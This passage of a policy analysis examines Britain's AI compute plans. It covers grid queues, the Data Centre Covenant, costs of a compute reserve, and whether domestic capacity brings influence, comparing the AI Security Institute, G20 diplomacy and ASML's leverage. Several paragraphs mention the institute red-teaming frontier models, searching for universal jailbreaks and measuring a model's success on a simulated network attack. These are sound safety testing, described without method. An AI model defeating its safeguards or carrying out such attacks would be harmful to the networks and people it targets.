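The official queue for grid connections makes the shortage look even worse than it is. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the energy regulator Ofgem found that contracted requests for new connections grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. That is nearly three times Great Britain's peak demand of 45 GW on 11 February 2026. Joining the queue cost little and gave developers a chance of power that might become very valuable. About 140 data centres accounted for 50 GW, but only 71 of them, with about 20 GW, had both a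 financial commitment and a final decision to invest.

The letter's programme would need about 1.5% of the February peak. The grid could supply that if the programme went to the front of the queue, and the UK government is creating two ways to move projects forward. Officials will be able to give priority projects the capacity freed when others drop out, and to reserve future capacity at a particular place. Ministers hope these changes will bring power to growth zones up to five years sooner. But moving the programme to the front would make other projects, perhaps a factory or a housing estate, wait longer.

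Evidence on stalled projects suggests that power is not the only problem. *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reports that just 13% of planned data centre capacity is under construction and more than two fifths has no announced tenant. The figures come from the research group Science Works, whose contributor Will Stone said that "demand for UK compute might be low too". The consultancy Barbour ABI counted 173 projects totalling more than 14 GW, according to ServerNews' *173 проекта на 14 ГВт* (2026). If 13% of that capacity were under construction, it would be about 1.8 GW, well short of 6 GW.

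The lack of tenants could support either side. A procurement guarantee would help a developer without customers to borrow, so the signatories could cite the figure as proof of a market failure. A sceptic could reply that customers don't want expensive British computing, in which case a guarantee would make the taxpayer buy capacity that nobody else will. To find out which is right, someone would have to ask potential customers whether they would rent the capacity at American prices. If they would, the obstacle is cost and the government could pay just the difference, but if they wouldn't, there is little reason to build.

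Developers can also exaggerate what they have. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (July 2026) reported a *Guardian* investigation that found a project in rural Scotland had misrepresented its plans to bring in a nuclear reactor's worth of power. A government that offers purchase guarantees would need engineers who can check such claims before it signs.

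Planning is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Councils in England must give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and developers can choose to have a minister decide their application instead. Alexander found that most new capacity will bypass local planning. This speeds up approval, but nearby residents who can't object to their council may object to their MP or go to court.

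Local opposition is growing, and developers can offer few permanent jobs. Clark and colleagues report that the Blyth campus is expected to employ 400 people on site, or one permanent job for every £25m invested. Construction would employ more people, but only for a few years. Data centres already use about 2.5% of Britain's electricity, and the sector's consumption may quadruple by 2030. Families worried about their energy bills may reasonably wonder why data centres should get priority.

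### The Data Centre Covenant

The government's answer to both the grid shortage and the opposition is the Data Centre Covenant, which the Treasury published with the Budget on 28 October. It is voluntary. Developers of "strategic" data centres who want special help have to pass five tests:

1. **Electricity bills.** They pay the energy costs they create, make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request and support clean power.
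2. **Communities.** They agree a Local Benefit Plan with local people and make a substantial investment, linked to the size of the site, on top of normal planning payments.
3. **Environment.** They limit their use of public water, reuse waste heat where someone nearby can take it, and report their energy and water use every year. A new site should draw no more than 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches its computers.
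4. **Jobs and suppliers.** They create local jobs and apprenticeships, favour British suppliers and help to develop and use British AI hardware.
5. **Security.** They provide secure computing for the NHS and other public services, work with the National Cyber Security Centre and take part in exercises on which services to put first in an emergency.

In return, a group of ministers led by the AI minister will help the most valuable projects get power. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) lists the measures. Ministers can reserve grid connections or reallocate those that other projects give up. They will look for places with spare capacity before 2030 and help developers transfer existing connection contracts to more important sites. As a last resort, "exceptionally strategic" projects may generate their own power on site until the grid connection is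 ready.

This exchange is sensible because a faster connection is worth a great deal to a developer and costs the Treasury very little. If servers last six years, a site with £13.6bn of them loses about £2.3bn in value for each year they stand idle. An extra £100m for the local community would be a small price for getting power a year sooner.

But the government hasn't yet defined "strategic", set amounts for local investment or stated a penalty for developers who break their promises. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres there, called the policy "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026). Jones is right about existing sites, whose developers can ignore the tests without losing anything. For new sites, ministers could enforce the tests by withholding the grid connection until the developer has signed a binding agreement.

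The biggest gap for the letter's purposes is that none of the five tests concerns who owns or operates the site. An American cloud company could pass them all, move up the queue for power and then have to obey an American order to stop serving British customers. The best place to fix this is the security test, where ministers could require each strategic site to have a plan for a British operator to take over in an emergency. They could rehearse the plan in the exercises they already intend to hold.

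### A reserve for essential services only

A much smaller programme could protect the services that can't do without AI. Its size depends on how many organisations need protection and how many chips each one needs, and nobody has published either number. The table uses invented numbers for both, and Bernstein's October costs for Vera Rubin.

| Organisations | Chips each | Total chips | Cost to build | Power |
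|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | £1.1bn | 39 MW |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | £4.6bn | 156 MW |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | £23bn | 780 MW |

Two hundred chips would be fairly generous for most organisations. Cosine's Lumen Outpost needs eight chips per copy, so 200 chips could run 25 copies, and each can usually handle dozens of requests at once. That should be enough for a bank to check suspicious payments or for a group of hospitals to read urgent scans, although it wouldn't give every employee an assistant. A £20bn reserve makes sense only if nearly 200 organisations each need about a thousand of the newest chips, and the signatories would have to explain what those organisations would use them for.

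The smallest reserve in the table looks like much better insurance than the full programme. It would cost about £1.5bn over five years, including electricity. If a complete cut-off from American models would cost Britain £20bn, as in the earlier example, and the reserve would prevent half of that damage, it would break even at a cut-off risk of about 3% a year. Nobody knows whether the risk is that high, but it is within the range a cautious government should consider.

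Researchers and start-ups could use the reserve's machines in normal years, on condition that essential services could take them over in an emergency. The government could also pay a few British-run private data centres for the right to take over part of their capacity, since the smallest reserve needs 39 MW, about 8% of a 500 MW site. It would have to pay them enough to compensate customers who lost their machines. It would also need to test the handover regularly, because hospital software may not run on another company's machines without changes.

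### Whether to wait for cheaper chips

Falling prices are a good reason to delay, but whether to wait also depends on how likely a cut-off is. The servers in the smallest reserve would cost nearly £0.8bn today. If the price of a given amount of computing halves in two years, as it nearly did between Nvidia's last two generations, waiting would save about £0.4bn. If a cut-off had a 2% chance of happening each year and the reserve would prevent £10bn of damage, two years without it would cost an expected £0.4bn, which cancels the saving. On these assumptions, ministers should wait only if they think the annual chance is below 2%.

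Prices don't always fall, though, and a buyer who tries to time this market could easily get it wrong. 卜 reports that the price of NAND, the memory used for storage, rose more than elevenfold between April 2023 and May 2026. Between June and October 2026, Bernstein cut its estimate for a Vera Rubin rack from $9.1m to $7.5m, and warned that memory prices were still volatile.

The government has much less reason to delay the grid connection, the land and the building. They take the longest, account for about a third of the total cost, and won't get cheaper when Nvidia releases a better chip. The government could secure a site and its power now, install enough machines for the most urgent services, and leave room for later chips. It would commit less money at the start and learn how much capacity customers use before buying the rest. If the United States restricted exports in the meantime, the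 later chips might not be available, so the first batch should be large enough for the country to manage without them.

### What the public finances allow

The government could afford part of the programme but would struggle to afford all of it. Its margins for 2029–30 are £15bn under the day-to-day spending rule and £24bn under the debt rule, based on forecasts by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster. According to the Treasury's Budget document, higher debt interest since the spring more than accounts for the fall in the day-to-day margin, which should recover to £22bn in 2030–31. That would be the programme's fourth year if it began in 2027–28.

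Public investment counts mainly against the debt rule, where there is more room. The government already plans over £120bn more investment during this Parliament than its predecessor did, and £20bn would be about a sixth of that. But the day-to-day rule counts the yearly loss in value of public assets, and AI chips lose value much faster than railways or hospitals. If the state owned everything that £20bn could build, the servers would lose about £2.3bn of value a year. Electricity would cost up to £1.5bn a year, and interest at an assumed 5% would add £1bn. The total would be up to £4.8bn a year, about a third of the £15bn margin, before any income from customers.

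Income from customers could cover anywhere from very little to most of this, depending on how busy the machines were. Under co-investment, private owners would take on some of the risk but expect a return for it. The Treasury could instead borrow the whole £1.1bn for the smallest reserve in 2029–30 and use less than 5% of its margin under the debt rule.

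## Whether domestic capacity gives a country influence over AI

The letter's signatories expect countries with compute, models and effective procurement to gain both resilience (the ability to cope with other people's decisions) and influence (the ability to change them).

In the reported passages, the signatories don't explain how domestic capacity would bring influence. Capacity could help Britain bargain with suppliers, write technical standards that developers follow, or gain entry to negotiations between governments. Britain might also come to control a part that other countries can't do without.

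### Bargaining with suppliers

Suppose a ministry gets £30m of benefit a year from an American model. If it has no alternative, the supplier can charge almost the whole £30m. If the ministry could instead run an open-weight model on British machines, getting £20m of benefit a year for £8m, that option would leave it £12m better off, so it would refuse to pay the American supplier more than £18m. Having the British machines available could therefore save the ministry up to £12m a year, even if it kept using the American model.

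Competition between American suppliers already gives the UK much of the bargaining power that domestic capacity would. A ministry that dislikes Anthropic's price can ask OpenAI or Google for theirs. British computing capacity would strengthen the ministry's position mainly if the American companies acted together, or if the US government forced them to. If that government ordered export restrictions on security grounds, there might be nothing to bargain over, because its officials wouldn't be seeking a better price.

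### What the AI Security Institute has gained without a British frontier model

Manthorpe called Britain "the leading middle power for AI" in June, although no British-owned company makes a frontier model. The AI Security Institute, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023, probably deserves much of the credit. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) reports that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. They test whether new models can do dangerous things, such as carry out a cyber attack, and try to get round the safeguards meant to prevent this.

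Developers give government testers access voluntarily, and that access is sometimes extensive. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers their models, documentation, details of their safeguards and tools that the public can't use. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

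The European Union has its own AI law and a much larger market than Britain. But its cyber security agency began testing a Mythos model only in September, after months of talks, The Next Web reports, while Britain had access by April. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the June export order delayed the EU's access, but expertise seems to have mattered more than market size. A developer benefits when skilled testers find flaws before criminals do, and outsiders are more likely to believe a government's verdict than the company's own.

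The institute also has some influence over standards. If it designs a good test that other governments adopt, developers have a reason to build models that pass. It released its testing software, Inspect, for free in 2024, and other testing groups now use it.

Testing AI models takes some British compute. The AI Security Institute has compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models, and found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute can download and test open-weight models without anybody's permission if it has the machines to run them, but it doesn't need many. A thousand chips would be less than 1% of the 175,000 that £20bn could buy, and the £120m for the institute in October's Budget is 0.6% of the £20bn the letter asks for.

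### Influence over a developer but not over its government

In the weeks before Fable 5 came out, the institute helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the institute and the other testers spent thousands of hours on this in total. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of requests. British users still lost access to the model in the June cut-off.

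The institute could influence how Anthropic protected Fable 5, but American officials decided who could use it. Britain's contribution to testing didn't earn it an exemption. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that the order shut out foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using the technology for cyber defence. A large British data centre programme would have reduced the order's effect on Britain, but there is little reason to think it would have changed the decision.

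The institute's own access proved fragile in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that British officials began to fear Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. On 24 September, four days before City AM reported the letter, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying this was "because they're American companies". The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

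The signatories could fairly cite this as evidence that influence without control doesn't last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute went further, calling any British strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute for more than two years "unserious". McBride thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see testing by foreigners as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

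But the White House had backed down by 11 October. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, gave some credit to a summit where King Charles brought together ministers and technology executives. Britain's computing capacity barely changed between September and October, so it can't explain the reversal. Diplomacy may have worked, or Washington may have changed its mind for its own reasons. In Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last, saying that a country reliant on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

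A British frontier model wouldn't solve this problem. The institute could test it without asking the US government, but criminals and hostile states would keep using American and Chinese models, which are the ones the institute most needs to understand.

Procurement might help more. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued in September that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Even without a new law, ministers could refuse to buy any model the institute hadn't tested. Developers who wanted the contracts would have a commercial reason to cooperate. But if the White House objected, US developers would probably give up a British contract rather than defy their own government.

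### The G20 presidency and the Manchester Compact

On the day City AM reported the letter, Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told Labour's annual conference that the threat from AI was "daunting" by its own inventors' account, and that governments couldn't leave companies, whose purpose is to maximise profits, to set the guardrails. His remarks, which Koopman reported alongside the letter, also concern who makes decisions about AI. But his remedy was international rules, which Britain would pursue when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

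Burnham had announced that plan a few days earlier, presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. It became more specific on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a proposed "Manchester Compact":

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in;
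- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham has also offered the institute's help to other countries.

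None of this depends on how many data centres Britain has. The G20 presidency rotates, and Burnham told MPs that Britain had a "convening role" and no monopoly on wisdom, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Even the checks on developers might need little British computing, because Burnham suggested placing the independent experts inside the AI companies, where they could presumably use the companies' machines. Britain would need more people skilled enough to carry out the checks.

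A country that hosts a summit can choose the agenda but can't make others agree to it. Britain held the first AI safety summit in 2023, and both the United States and China signed its declaration. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the joint statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. Yvette Cooper, Miliband's predecessor, also argued that Britain was well placed to bring countries together. The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules* points out that getting Washington and Beijing to agree is the hard part. The G20 usually works by consensus and can't enforce its declarations.

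Agreement looks most likely on reporting incidents, because Donald Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If the G20 adopts that guardrail, Britain will deserve some credit for the wording, but the US government already wanted something like it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) also describes a British government struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go and which risks they should cover.

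The fourth guardrail could make Britain's access less secure. Burnham wants developers to concentrate powerful models "in the hands of good actors". A strict version would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, which are Britain's cheapest backup. It would also give the US government a respectable reason to decide which foreigners may use American models, as it did in June. British negotiators should therefore ask for a promise of continued access for allies in the same agreement.

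### The Dutch machines that everyone needs

The Netherlands has more leverage over AI than its size would suggest because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only one that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest circuits on a chip, and the factories that make the best AI chips rely on them. ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export them.

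In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of one of these machines to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials lobbied against the sale for months, and the Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019. ASML has never delivered such a machine to China. After more American pressure, the Dutch also restricted exports of some of ASML's older machines in 2023. Three days after they published those rules, Beijing announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Many observers took this as retaliation. ASML had a lot to lose, since China provided more than a third of its sales in 2024.

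The United States also has leverage over ASML, whose most advanced machines use a light source that the company makes in San Diego. In October 2023 the US government applied its own export rules to some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover.

The Dutch did gain a say, since both powers had to deal with The Hague and ASML could go on selling many of its older machines to China. But the Dutch used their leverage mostly as Washington wanted, and it didn't secure their access to AI. The June 2026 order barred Dutch citizens from Anthropic's new models just as it barred Britons. In theory, the Dutch could have threatened to withhold machines from American chip factories, but that would have hurt ASML and risked Washington cutting off the company's supply of parts.

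General data-centre capacity has hardly any of the features that give the Dutch even this much leverage. The table compares this capacity with ASML's machines and with two British assets, the AI Security Institute and the chip designer Arm.

| Asset | Who abroad needs it | Nearest substitute | How others could restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's most advanced machines | Makers of the most advanced chips | None on sale | The US controls exports of American parts |
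| Arm's chip designs | Makers of phone and server chips | RISC-V, or Intel's and AMD's designs | Its Japanese owner or the US could limit sales |
| The institute's testing | AI developers and other governments | American government and private testers | The US can ask developers not to share models |
| Data centres built with £20bn | Hardly anyone | Data centres in other countries | The US can stop exporting chips |

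The machines proposed in the letter would mainly serve British users, so ministers would have nothing to withhold from foreign users. If ministers rented some of the capacity to foreign companies and then threatened to stop, the companies could move to much larger American sites.

The United Arab Emirates is the best counterexample. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE gained better access to American chips. American companies wanted its energy and its investors' money. Britain can't easily copy this because its electricity is expensive and its grid connections are slow. American companies will also operate much of the Abu Dhabi site, so the UAE gained influence partly by giving up the kind of control the signatories want.

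Britain's best chance of Dutch-style leverage is in specialised technology. Cavanaugh and Singer see British companies such as the chip start-ups Fractile and OLIX as "something to offer the United States and China" in return for their AI. Ministers have a similar idea of leverage, and Arm's experience shows that it is plausible. In 2022 Arm reportedly decided not to offer its fastest server designs to the Chinese company Alibaba, because it didn't expect Britain or the United States to license the export. But neither start-up is nearly as hard to replace as ASML, and most chip start-ups never will be. If one of them did become indispensable, ministers could expect American officials to scrutinise its sales to China.
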